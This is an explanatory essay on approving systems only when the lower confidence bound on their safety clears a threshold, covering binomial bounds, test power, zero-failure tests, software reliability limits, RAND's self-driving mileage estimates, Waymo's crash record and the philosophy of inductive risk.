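# Approving a system only when the lower confidence bound on its safety clears the required level

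## The approval rule and the statistics behind it

Under a lower-bound rule, a regulator approves a product only if, based on a finite test, it would still be safe enough at the pessimistic end of the statistical uncertainty. A good average result is not enough, because a small test can produce one by luck. Regulators of medical products, aircraft, structures and nuclear plants use versions of the rule. Developers of AI systems face the same problem, since they also have to judge safety from a limited number of trials.

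A system's true safety is the share of all the cases it will encounter in use that it would handle correctly. Nobody observes this share. A test yields only a safety estimate, the best single figure that the tested cases support. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with the same gap between estimate and true value whenever a company submits a new diagnostic test. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) points out that a study covers only a subset of the intended patients, so another subset, or the same patients on another day, would probably give different numbers.

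### The rule in two forms

Before the test, the regulator sets a threshold, the level of safety required for approval. After the test, an analyst computes a confidence bound from the data, using a method designed so that the bound falls on the correct side of the true value in a stated share of repeated tests. That share is the confidence level, commonly 95%. A one-sided bound guards against error in only one direction, which suits a regulator worried that the system may be less safe than it looks.

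The rule then has two equivalent forms:

- Safety above a floor: approve only if the lower confidence bound on safety exceeds the threshold.
- Harm below a ceiling: approve only if the upper confidence bound on the failure rate is below the limit.

Since the failure rate is one minus the success rate, a lower bound of 99.1% on success is equivalent to an upper bound of 0.9% on failure. People choose between the two forms mostly by habit, setting a minimum success rate for diagnostic tests and a maximum when the requirement is written as a failure rate.

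A device may have to meet several minimums at once. Shrestha and Dahal (2026) give such a rule for a diagnostic device in *What FDA Reviewers Will Ask About Your Sensitivity/Specificity Sample Size*, a guide from the medical-device consultancy Innolitics. The lower confidence bound on the device's sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) must reach one minimum, and the lower bound on its specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly rules out) must reach another. They call this a good design choice but note that FDA does not require it of every device. They reject "sensitivity will exceed 0.80" as a criterion because nobody could check it. A usable criterion specifies the quantity, the population, the interval method, the confidence level and the inequality.

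Some rules set a minimum for the estimate and a lower minimum for the confidence bound. Under US requirements for influenza tests, as Innolitics reproduces them, the estimated sensitivity to influenza B must be at least 80% and its lower bound at least 70%. Together, the two minimums allow for some sampling error but still exclude a device whose good estimate comes from very few patients.

### An example with 1,000 cases

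Suppose a regulator allows a system to fail in at most 1% of cases, and an evaluator tests it on 1,000 cases drawn at random from those it will handle in use. The cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one does not make a failure on the next more or less likely.

Take some candidate value *p* for the true failure rate. If *p* were correct, the number of failures *X* in *n* cases would follow the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing *k* failures or fewer would be

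P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* cases fail. As *p* rises, a result as good as the observed one becomes less likely. The exact 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to 5%. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson method; in software, the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k*.

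With 4 failures in 1,000, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.91%, below the regulator's 1% limit, so the system is approved. A fifth failure raises the bound to about 1.05%, so the system is not approved, even though its estimated failure rate is only 0.5%.

The same verdict follows without solving for the bound at all. It is enough to set *p* at the limit of 1% and ask how often a system that bad would do this well:

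| Failures in 1,000 | Chance of exactly this many, if the true rate is 1% | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.22% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 0.74% | 1.01% |
| 4 | 1.86% | 2.87% |
| 5 | 3.75% | 6.61% |

A system at the limit would show 4 failures or fewer in 2.9% of such tests, which is below the 5% that the regulator tolerates. It would show 5 or fewer in 6.6% of them, which is above 5%. The regulator would therefore approve a system with 4 failures but not one with 5, although the estimated failure rate rises only from 0.4% to 0.5%, because any rule with a cut-off must separate some similar results.

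### Starting from "not safe enough"

The second way to reach the verdict is a hypothesis test, in which we start with an assumption and reject it only if the data would be surprising were it true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the assumption can be the familiar one of "no effect", or it can be that a quantity lies on one side of a chosen value, which they call a one-sided or dividing hypothesis. A confidence interval contains all the values that the corresponding test would not reject, so the bound and the test are two ways of presenting the same calculation.

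The lower-bound rule starts from the assumption that the system is not safe enough, meaning that its failure rate exceeds 1%. The applicant (the company or developer seeking approval) must supply data that would be surprising if this were true. Non-inferiority trials in medicine use the same approach to test whether a new treatment is no worse than an existing one by more than a set amount.

A regulator could start from the opposite assumption, that the system is safe, and refuse approval only if the test produces more failures than would be plausible at a true failure rate of 1%. In the example, a system with that rate would produce 16 or more failures in 4.8% of tests and 15 or more in 8.2%, so the regulator would refuse at 16 failures and approve at 15. Alternatively, the regulator could ignore sampling error and compare the estimated failure rate with the limit.

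| Rule | Most failures in 1,000 that still pass | Safety estimate at that point (as a failure rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Start from "not safe enough" (lower-bound rule) | 4 | 0.4% |
| Compare the estimate with the limit | 10 | 1.0% |
| Start from "safe" | 15 | 1.5% |

With between 5 and 15 failures, the data are compatible at the 95% level with both a system that meets the limit and one that does not, so the decision depends on the starting assumption.

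The two tests also limit different mistakes. Wrongful approval means approving a system that does not meet the threshold, and wrongful refusal means refusing one that does. Under the lower-bound rule at 95% confidence, any system that does not meet the threshold has at most a 5% chance of approval. (In the example the maximum is 2.9%, because failures come in whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%.) The rule does not cap the chance of wrongful refusal, which depends on how much testing the applicant does. A test that starts by assuming the system is safe caps the chance of wrongful refusal at 5%, but its chance of wrongful approval depends on the size of the test.

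That difference matters most when there is little data. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 cases and the system fails one, an observed failure rate of 5%. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would fail at least one of 20 cases about 18% of the time, so a test that presumes the system is safe would approve it, even though the observed rate is five times the limit. The lower-bound rule would not approve the system even if it passed all 20 cases, since the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 14%. Greenland and colleagues warn that noise in a small study can hide even a large effect, so the lack of a statistically significant problem is no evidence that the problem is small. It may mean only that the evaluator ran too few cases.

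### Perfect scores on small samples

A much-repeated example from diagnostic testing is a device that correctly identifies 5 out of 5 infected patients. Its estimated sensitivity is 100%, but the lower end of the two-sided 95% confidence interval is only 56.6%. For 30 out of 30, the lower end is 88.6%. Shrestha and Dahal give both figures and credit the first to a paper by FDA staff.

The example comes from *FDA Perspectives on Diagnostic Device Clinical Studies for Respiratory Infections* (Russek-Cohen, Feldblyum and colleagues, 2011), an overview for companies that develop such tests. The paper includes it because some infections are so rare that a large study may contain only a handful of infected patients. A digitised text of the paper has 55.6% instead of 56.6%. This looks like a misprint, because a note to the paper's table identifies the method as the score interval, an approximation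 to the binomial calculation. For a perfect record of *n* out of *n*, the lower end of that interval is *n*/(*n* + 1.96²), which gives 5/8.84, or 56.6%, for *n* = 5 and 88.6% for *n* = 30. Russek-Cohen and colleagues add that a device that misses no infections needs at least 35 infected patients before its lower bound passes 90%, which agrees with the formula. They describe FDA as considering both the observed sensitivity and its lower bound, so the paper does not show that the agency uses the bound as its only pass mark.

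These figures depend on whether the bound is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, whereas a one-sided 95% lower bound allows the full 5% at the lower end. According to a software manual on CRAN, the public archive of packages for the statistical language R, the p-value (the chance of data at least this extreme if the tested value were true) in a one-sided test, such as a test of non-inferiority, falls below 0.025 exactly when the two-sided 95% interval excludes the tested value. An applicant who has to clear the required level with the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is therefore held to 97.5% one-sided confidence.

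| Lower limit on the success rate | 5 of 5 correct | 30 of 30 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided 95% interval, score method | 56.6% | 88.6% |
| Two-sided 95% interval, exact method | 47.8% | 88.4% |
| One-sided 95% bound, exact method | 54.9% | 90.5% |

Against a threshold of 90%, the device with 30 correct out of 30 passes on the bottom row and fails on the two above it. The result in the 1,000-case example also depends on the convention. With 4 failures, the upper end of the exact two-sided 95% interval is about 1.02%, so a regulator who used that interval would refuse the system, because at most 3 failures would be allowed. Both conventions are valid, but an applicant who may choose between them after seeing the data faces a less strict rule than the written one. Shrestha and Dahal therefore tell developers to specify the method in advance and not to switch.

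Sample size also affects the lower end of the interval when the score is imperfect. For a sensitivity of 90%, the lower end of the score interval is about 70% with 20 patients and about 85% with 200. In a worked example from the FDA guidance, a new test detects 44 of 51 patients with a condition, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 86.3% and a two-sided interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. If the threshold were 80%, the estimate would clear it but the lower end would not.

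### What 95% confidence does not mean

A pass at 95% confidence does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being safe, although that misreading is very common. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies of how people interpret these statistics, found that researchers, students and professionals widely mistake confidence intervals for probability statements about the true value, and that advanced training in statistics does not eliminate this mistake.

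The 95% describes the method, not the bound for any one system, which is either on the correct side of the true value or not. Greenland and colleagues explain that the statistician Jerzy Neyman built confidence intervals so that, over a long run of valid applications, 95% of them would contain the true value. He insisted that this was a property of the run and not of any single interval.

In an extreme case, every system that developers submit might have a true failure rate just over the 1% limit. Under the rule in the example, almost 3 in 100 of them would pass by luck. The method would be working as designed, since wrongful approvals would be well under 5% of tests, but every approved system would be over the limit. If all the submitted systems were instead far safer than required, every approval would be correct. To turn a test result into a probability that the system is safe, the regulator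 therefore also needs a judgement, made without the test result, of how safe such systems are likely to be.

According to the FDA guidance, a confidence bound also covers only the uncertainty that comes from which subjects happened to enter the study. Adding subjects reduces that uncertainty but not bias. One of the guidance's examples is a study that enrols very healthy people and severely ill ones but leaves out the patients in between, who are harder to diagnose. The device then looks better than it will in practice, whatever the sample size.

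A larger test can even make matters worse by making a wrong estimate look precise. Suppose a system fails in 1.5% of cases, but the people or software grading its output notice only half of the failures. In a test of 100,000 cases, they would record about 750 failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be roughly 0.8%. The system would pass almost every time, and a larger test would make this wrongful approval even more likely.

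The calculation can also go wrong when observations are not independent, and the result won't show it. Shrestha and Dahal warn that treating ten lesions in one patient as ten separate observations makes the interval too narrow. They give a similar warning about developers who choose a device's operating point (the score at which it reports a disease) after inspecting the test results. Greenland and colleagues make the more general point that the stated confidence holds only if the whole statistical model does, meaning every assumption about how people collected the data, analysed them and selected results for presentation. A regulator who applies the lower-bound rule to a badly sampled or selectively reported test therefore can't rely on the stated 95% confidence.

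### Threshold, confidence level and consequence

A regulator can separately make three decisions that discussions of strict approval often conflate. The threshold reflects how much harm is acceptable. The confidence level reflects how often the regulator is prepared to approve a system that exceeds the threshold. The third decision is what happens to a system that fails the test.

The first two both change the number of failures that an applicant may show, so they are easy to mistake for each other. For 1,000 cases and exact one-sided bounds, the largest passing numbers are:

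| Limit on the true failure rate | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 2% | 13 | 12 | 9 |

If a maximum of 4 failures seems too strict, the rule could be loosened by lowering the confidence level to 90%, which allows 5, or by raising the failure-rate limit to 2%, which allows 12. Lowering the confidence level keeps the same safety standard but makes it more likely that a system that misses it will be approved. Raising the limit relaxes the standard itself, so it would admit less safe systems even with unlimited data, when their failure rates would be known exactly and the confidence level would no longer matter.

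The confidence calculation does not determine what a regulator should do when a system fails the approval rule. A system with 5 failures in 1,000 has not been shown to be unsafe. The failure rate most compatible with its result is 0.5%, well inside the limit, and Greenland and colleagues stress that data which fail to overturn an assumption do not confirm it. When a system has not yet been shown to be safe enough, the regulator can refuse it, ask for a larger test, or approve it for a narrower use with monitoring. The lower-bound rule in its plain form requires refusal, and anyone defending that choice has to argue from the consequences of approving an unsafe system and of refusing a safe one.

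Greenland and colleagues hold that a statistical test should never be the sole input to a decision. Taken strictly, that would rule out approving any system merely because its lower bound cleared the threshold. Clearing the threshold could still be a necessary condition for approval. The regulator would reject any system that missed it, and would approve one that met it only if also satisfied with how the applicant chose the cases, graded the failures and selected the results.

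## How much testing the rule demands

A larger test makes the lower-bound rule less likely to refuse a safe system. The probability that a system with a given true safety level passes is called the test's power, and the number of cases needed for adequate power rises quickly as the required safety level gets stricter.

### Power in the 1,000-case example

In the 1,000-case example, the rule allows at most 4 failures, while a rule based only on the estimate allows up to 10. The table shows the chance of passing each rule at different true failure rates.

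| True failure rate | Chance of passing the lower-bound rule (4 failures or fewer) | Chance of passing on the estimate alone (10 or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 82% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 44% | 99% |
| 0.75% | 13% | 86% |
| 1% | 3% | 58% |
| 1.5% | 0.1% | 12% |

The lower-bound rule rejects a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% more than half the time, even though the regulator allows 1%. A developer can be fairly sure of passing only if the system's true failure rate is near 0.2%. A rule based on the estimate alone hardly ever rejects systems this safe, but it approves a system just over the limit about 58% of the time.

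Moving the cut-off only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, whereas more cases reduce wrongful refusals while the cap on wrongful approvals stays at 5%. With more data, the permitted number of failures moves closer to 1% of the sample:

| Cases | Most failures that still pass | As a share of cases | Chance that a 0.5% system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.40% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 0.60% | 79% |
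| 3,000 | 20 | 0.67% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 38 | 0.76% | 99% |

Planners of clinical trials often aim for 80% power, which here takes about 2,000 cases. The number depends heavily on how far the system's failure rate is below the limit. A system that fails in 0.2% of cases needs 628 cases for at least 80% power, but one that fails in 0.8% needs roughly 14,000. As the gap narrows, the required sample grows with the inverse square of the gap. The developer can therefore run more tests or build a system that fails well below the limit.

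### Tests that allow no failures

The shortest test that can satisfy the rule is one in which nothing goes wrong. A system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5% for a system at the limit. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3, so *n* is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after *n* cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

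A failure rate limit of 1% requires 299 test cases without a failure, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. For equipment that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of cases. A limit of one failure in a billion hours requires about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a single copy about 340,000 years.

These figures are minimums, and a developer who plans for them runs a large risk of failing the test. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% completes 299 cases without a failure only 22% of the time, which is half its chance of passing the 1,000-case test. To pass a zero-failure test 80% of the time, a system needs a true failure rate of about one-thirteenth of the limit.

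### Software that must almost never fail

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of one failure in a billion hours for catastrophic failures in civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini consider it reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

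In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot show that software meets a target of this kind. They modeled a program as receiving a stream of inputs, each with the same small probability *p* of producing a wrong output. If *K* inputs arrive every hour, the chance of at least one failure in *t* hours is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ. They then considered a system whose chance of failing in a ten-hour mission must be one in a billion, which means one failure in 10 billion hours on average. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000.

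A single failure is also weak evidence about the failure rate. Butler and Finelli calculate that three failures are needed to limit the chance of rejecting a good system to 5% and the chance of accepting one ten times worse to about 1%. That test takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. The lower-bound rule would take about as long with the same number of copies, because it requires 30 billion hours without a failure.

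Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement is unlikely to shorten the test enough to make it practical. Butler and Finelli extrapolate from experimental data in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults appear early, leaving the rare ones. In one command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the period of failure-free testing has to start again after each repair.

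Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Checking for independence in more reliable programs would again take too much testing. If shared failures occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

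Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A system that receives one input a day but can be tested at ten inputs a second would need only about 1.3 years of testing to meet the same target. Flight control software handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so its testers can't save time this way.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the unknown failure rate. For an observer with no prior opinion, a program that has run for *t₀* hours without failure has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running another *t* hours without failure. This is one half when *t* equals *t₀*, so a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours first. Anyone unable to wait that long must get that confidence from evidence gathered before the test.

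Both arguments depend on a constant failure rate and on test inputs that resemble those in actual use. Butler and Finelli's black-box calculation also ignores any knowledge of how the program works. If the failure rate varies, even more testing is needed, because the tester has to estimate a rate for every stage of a mission. Leaving out design knowledge is easier to challenge, since engineers do learn something from simple designs and formal proofs. Littlewood and Strigini accept this but doubt that such evidence can close a gap of several orders of magnitude. They agree that extremely reliable software exists and give the example of the US Bell system's telephone switches, whose reliability became known through the operation of very many copies.

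Computing has become much cheaper since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate very long tests. The doubt now is whether the simulator is faithful and whether the software that marks the outputs as right or wrong can be trusted. They also correct readers who credit them with a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. How much an applicant can show depends on the system and the testing budget.

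### The RAND calculation for self-driving cars

The death rate of human drivers is a much less demanding target than aircraft standards. In the United States in 2013, 32,719 people died in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the zero-failure formula to this rate, treating each mile as an independent case. It calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they do no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

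Kalra and Paddock also consider cars that sometimes crash but are 20% safer than human drivers. They start by assuming that the cars are no safer than people, so their test is a lower-bound rule with the human rate as the required level.

| Miles needed at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures, to show a rate no higher than the human one | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
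| With failures, 80% power if the cars are 20% safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Cars 20% safer than human drivers would pass the test on deaths only half the time after 5 billion miles of driving. They would need 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing, and cars only 5% safer would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot establish safety before release by test driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

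The often-quoted 275 million miles is a minimum, as is any figure that assumes no failures. A car 20% safer than human drivers would complete that distance without a death only 9% of the time, and even a car ten times safer would fail the test about one time in four. A test that allowed one death would need about 435 million miles, and the car ten times safer would pass it 92% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the human rate is known exactly and that the car does not change. Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that the human rate is an estimate, and that it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) points out that developers modify the driving software throughout testing, and that a fatal crash could force a redesign that makes the earlier miles obsolete.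 It also shows that the 275 million miles could become 69 million or 476 million, depending on how confident the assessor was beforehand.

### What Waymo's crash record now shows

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since driven distances on the scale that RAND considered impractical. By the end of March 2026, its cars had covered 220.6 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* data hub. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

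The table shows the main outcomes and two rarer types of crash. The totals in the first three rows follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals (the binomial method's counterpart for events per mile) around the Waymo counts, with the human rate taken as known.

| Outcome, to March 2026 | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
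| Any reported injury | 863 | 156 | −82% | −85% to −79% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 371 | 66 | −82% | −86% to −77% |
| Serious injury or death | 50 | 3 | −94% | −99% to −82% |
| Airbag deployment, head-on crashes | 11 | 8 | −27% | −69% to +43% |
| Airbag deployment, secondary crashes | 25 | 17 | −32% | −60% to +9% |

If the threshold is the average human rate, the first three outcomes clear it easily. The last two do not, and Waymo's charts also mark them as not statistically significant. Under a stricter threshold of 80% fewer crashes than human drivers have, the reduction in serious injuries would still pass. The reduction in injuries of any kind would fail, because it is estimated at 82% but its lower confidence bound is only 79%. So a large reduction in a rare outcome can be easier to demonstrate than a smaller reduction in a common one.

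A perfect record can be weak evidence of safety. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta and gives the reduction as 100% in each. By the rule of three, a record with no crashes shows a lower rate than the human one only if human drivers would have had at least three such crashes over the same distance. At the published human rates, they would have had about 8 in Los Angeles, 2.7 in Austin and 1.2 in Atlanta, so only the Los Angeles record meets this requirement.

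Deaths are still too rare to assess separately, and the hub counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, 2.4 deaths would be expected in 220.6 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would not reach 95% confidence. Waymo's update of 24 September 2026 extends the record through June to over 270 million miles, still slightly short of RAND's 275 million. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death, without giving confidence intervals. It advises against using national averages as a benchmark because crash rates vary so much from place to place.

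#### Who made the comparison, and against whom

Most of the research comes from Waymo, whose safety researchers published earlier versions in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that they found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles. Their 2025 paper covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Waymo's summary of it gives reductions of 92% for crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% for those that injured cyclists. An order requires Waymo to send its crash reports to the federal road safety agency, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that outsiders can repeat the analysis.

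The human crash rate is harder to establish because police never hear of many minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report even slight contact. For injury crashes, Waymo raises the human rate to reflect a federal estimate that 32% go unreported. It concedes that it cannot easily put a confidence interval on that correction and that under-reporting may differ between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.9, and Waymo's reduction would be about 73%. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

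The estimate for serious injuries may leave out some crashes, because Waymo counts one only if a police report confirms the severity. If Waymo cannot obtain the report in time, it classes the severity as unknown. With only three confirmed crashes, a few of unknown severity could change the estimate noticeably. If five of those were serious, the total would be eight against 50 expected, a reduction of 84% with a lower confidence bound of about 68%.

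Critics also question whether the average driver is the right comparison, since that benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars. Insurance data offer a partial check because claims do not depend on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 25.3 million miles of driving with Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that in this study Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. Older cars therefore explain little of the gap. According to Waymo, nobody has comparable mileage data for sober, attentive drivers or for taxi drivers.

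The results apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. The human benchmark excludes freeways. Waymo adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive most, but not for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The record also combines several years of changing software, so its bounds describe the fleet's average over that period and may not hold for the current version.

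All these miles come from driverless operation on public roads, so a regulator who had required the same statistical evidence before allowing any driverless operation could not have obtained it. Kalra and Paddock expected this difficulty in 2016 and recommended pilot programmes, with regulators revising the safety requirements as the data came in.

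## The costs of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

If a regulator had applied the lower-bound rule to Waymo before its first driverless mile, it would have refused a fleet that has since had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Regulators using the rule would also refuse many safe systems when the test is small. Anyone who defends refusal as the default has to show that it does less harm than the unsafe approvals it prevents would have done.

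### The fail-safe argument

A fail-safe machine goes into a harmless state when something breaks. A train's air brakes, for example, come on by themselves if the line that holds them off starts to leak. Defenders of strict approval want a regulator to respond to uncertainty in the same way, with refusal as the harmless state. Their argument has four premises:

- Wrongful approval does more harm than wrongful refusal.
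- Refusal leaves the world in a tolerable state.
- Harm that follows approval is hard to reverse.
- Delay produces better evidence.

Wrongly refusing a new sedative does patients little harm, since doctors already have others that work, but wrongly approving one can be disastrous. Thalidomide, which went on sale as a sedative in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and withdrawing it in 1961 could not undo them. In the United States, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey delayed approval by asking the company for more safety data, and evidence of the harm arrived from abroad while she waited.

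The argument that wrongful approval is worse than wrongful refusal applies poorly to the first treatment for a fatal disease. A useless drug may bring side effects and false hope, but the patients who take it would have died anyway, whereas refusing a drug that works lets patients die who could have been saved. Refusal leaves these patients in an intolerable state, and their deaths are as irreversible as any harm from the drug. Delay may produce better evidence, but too late to help them.

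The costs of wrongful approval and wrongful refusal vary by product. If a regulator refuses self-driving cars, people go on driving, and fatal crashes continue. A company can ground its robotaxis within hours, which limits the damage from a wrongful approval, but a surgeon can't remove a faulty heart implant so easily. A regulator who delays a drug for a common disease can expect a larger trial to answer the open questions, whereas delaying driverless cars would mostly have delayed the evidence as well. Even Frances Kelsey's delay of thalidomide was useful partly because other countries had already let people take the drug.

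The fail-safe argument therefore supports refusal strongly for some products and hardly at all for others. How strict the regulator should be depends on how bad a wrongful approval would be compared with a wrongful refusal.

### From losses to a limit on probability

Let L_approval be the loss from approving an unsafe system and L_refusal the loss from refusing a safe one, both in the same unit, such as years of healthy life. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the regulator puts the probability that the system is unsafe at *p*, approval has an expected loss of p · L_approval and refusal has an expected loss of (1 − p) · L_refusal. Approval is the better choice when

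p · L_approval < (1 − p) · L_refusal,

which rearranges to

p < L_refusal / (L_approval + L_refusal).

| How many times worse wrongful approval is | Approve if the probability of being unsafe is below |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 19 times | 5% |
| 99 times | 1% |

A regulator who approves a drug only if the probability that approval is wrong is below 5% treats wrongful approval as at least 19 times worse than wrongful refusal. That ratio may be about right for a sedative, but for the first treatment for a fatal disease it should probably be below one. The regulator should then approve even a drug that is more likely than not to be useless.

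For simplicity, the formula gives every unsafe system the same loss. But a system that fails in 1.1% of cases does only slightly more harm than one that fails in 0.9%, even though a 1% limit makes only the first unsafe. A fuller calculation would average the harm over all the failure rates consistent with the evidence. It could favour refusal even when the system probably meets the limit, if some of the higher possible failure rates would be catastrophic.

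### A 5% limit on probability and a 5% error rate

A 95% confidence bound limits the chance that an unsafe system passes, whereas the formula uses the chance that a system with a given test result is unsafe. The 95% level therefore doesn't imply that wrongful approval is 19 times worse than wrongful refusal. The difference between the two probabilities depends largely on how many of the submitted systems are unsafe.

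Suppose that every system submitted for the 1,000-case test fails in either just over 1% of cases, which is unsafe, or 0.2%, which is safe. A system passes if it has 4 failures or fewer, so unsafe systems pass 2.9% of the time and safe ones pass 95% of the time. The last column of the table applies the formula with a wrongful approval counted as 19 times worse than a wrongful refusal.

| Unsafe share of submitted systems | Unsafe share of those that pass | Probability of being unsafe after exactly 4 failures | Most failures at which approval is the better choice |
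|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 4 |
| 50% | 2.9% | 17% | 3 |
| 90% | 21% | 65% | 1 |

The error rate is the same in every row, but the share of unsafe systems among those approved varies from 0.3% to 21%. A system that barely passes is more likely to be unsafe than the average system that passes. A safe system is about five times as likely as an unsafe one to have exactly 4 failures, so that result is fairly weak evidence of safety. If half of the submitted systems are unsafe, a regulator that considers wrongful approval 19 times as bad as wrongful refusal should refuse a system with 4 failures, even though it passes at 95% confidence.

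### Who judges how bad a mistake would be

The idea that the seriousness of a mistake should determine how much evidence is enough has a long history in philosophy. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that, because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. In his example from industrial quality control, everyone would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He argued that choosing a confidence level involves this value judgement, and quoted a statistics textbook that described the usual levels as conventions without any rigid theoretical justification.

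Philosophers now call this the argument from inductive risk. Inductive risk is the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how earlier philosophers separated how scientists arrive at a hypothesis from how they justify it, hoping to keep values out of the justification. But values could not be completely excluded there either.

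Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted that decisions should depend on how serious a mistake would be, but denied that scientists should make those decisions. A test may show that a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus. That probability might be high enough for vets to give the vaccine to pet monkeys but too low for doctors to give it to children. The hypothesis doesn't specify the use, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects it will mislead one group or the other. Applying the strictest standard to every use would be wrong for all the less demanding ones. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability and leave each user to weigh the consequences.

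Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a hypothesis as 90% probable means accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is 90%, and this too requires judging that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his own view. He also admitted that his account looks nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching probabilities to them.

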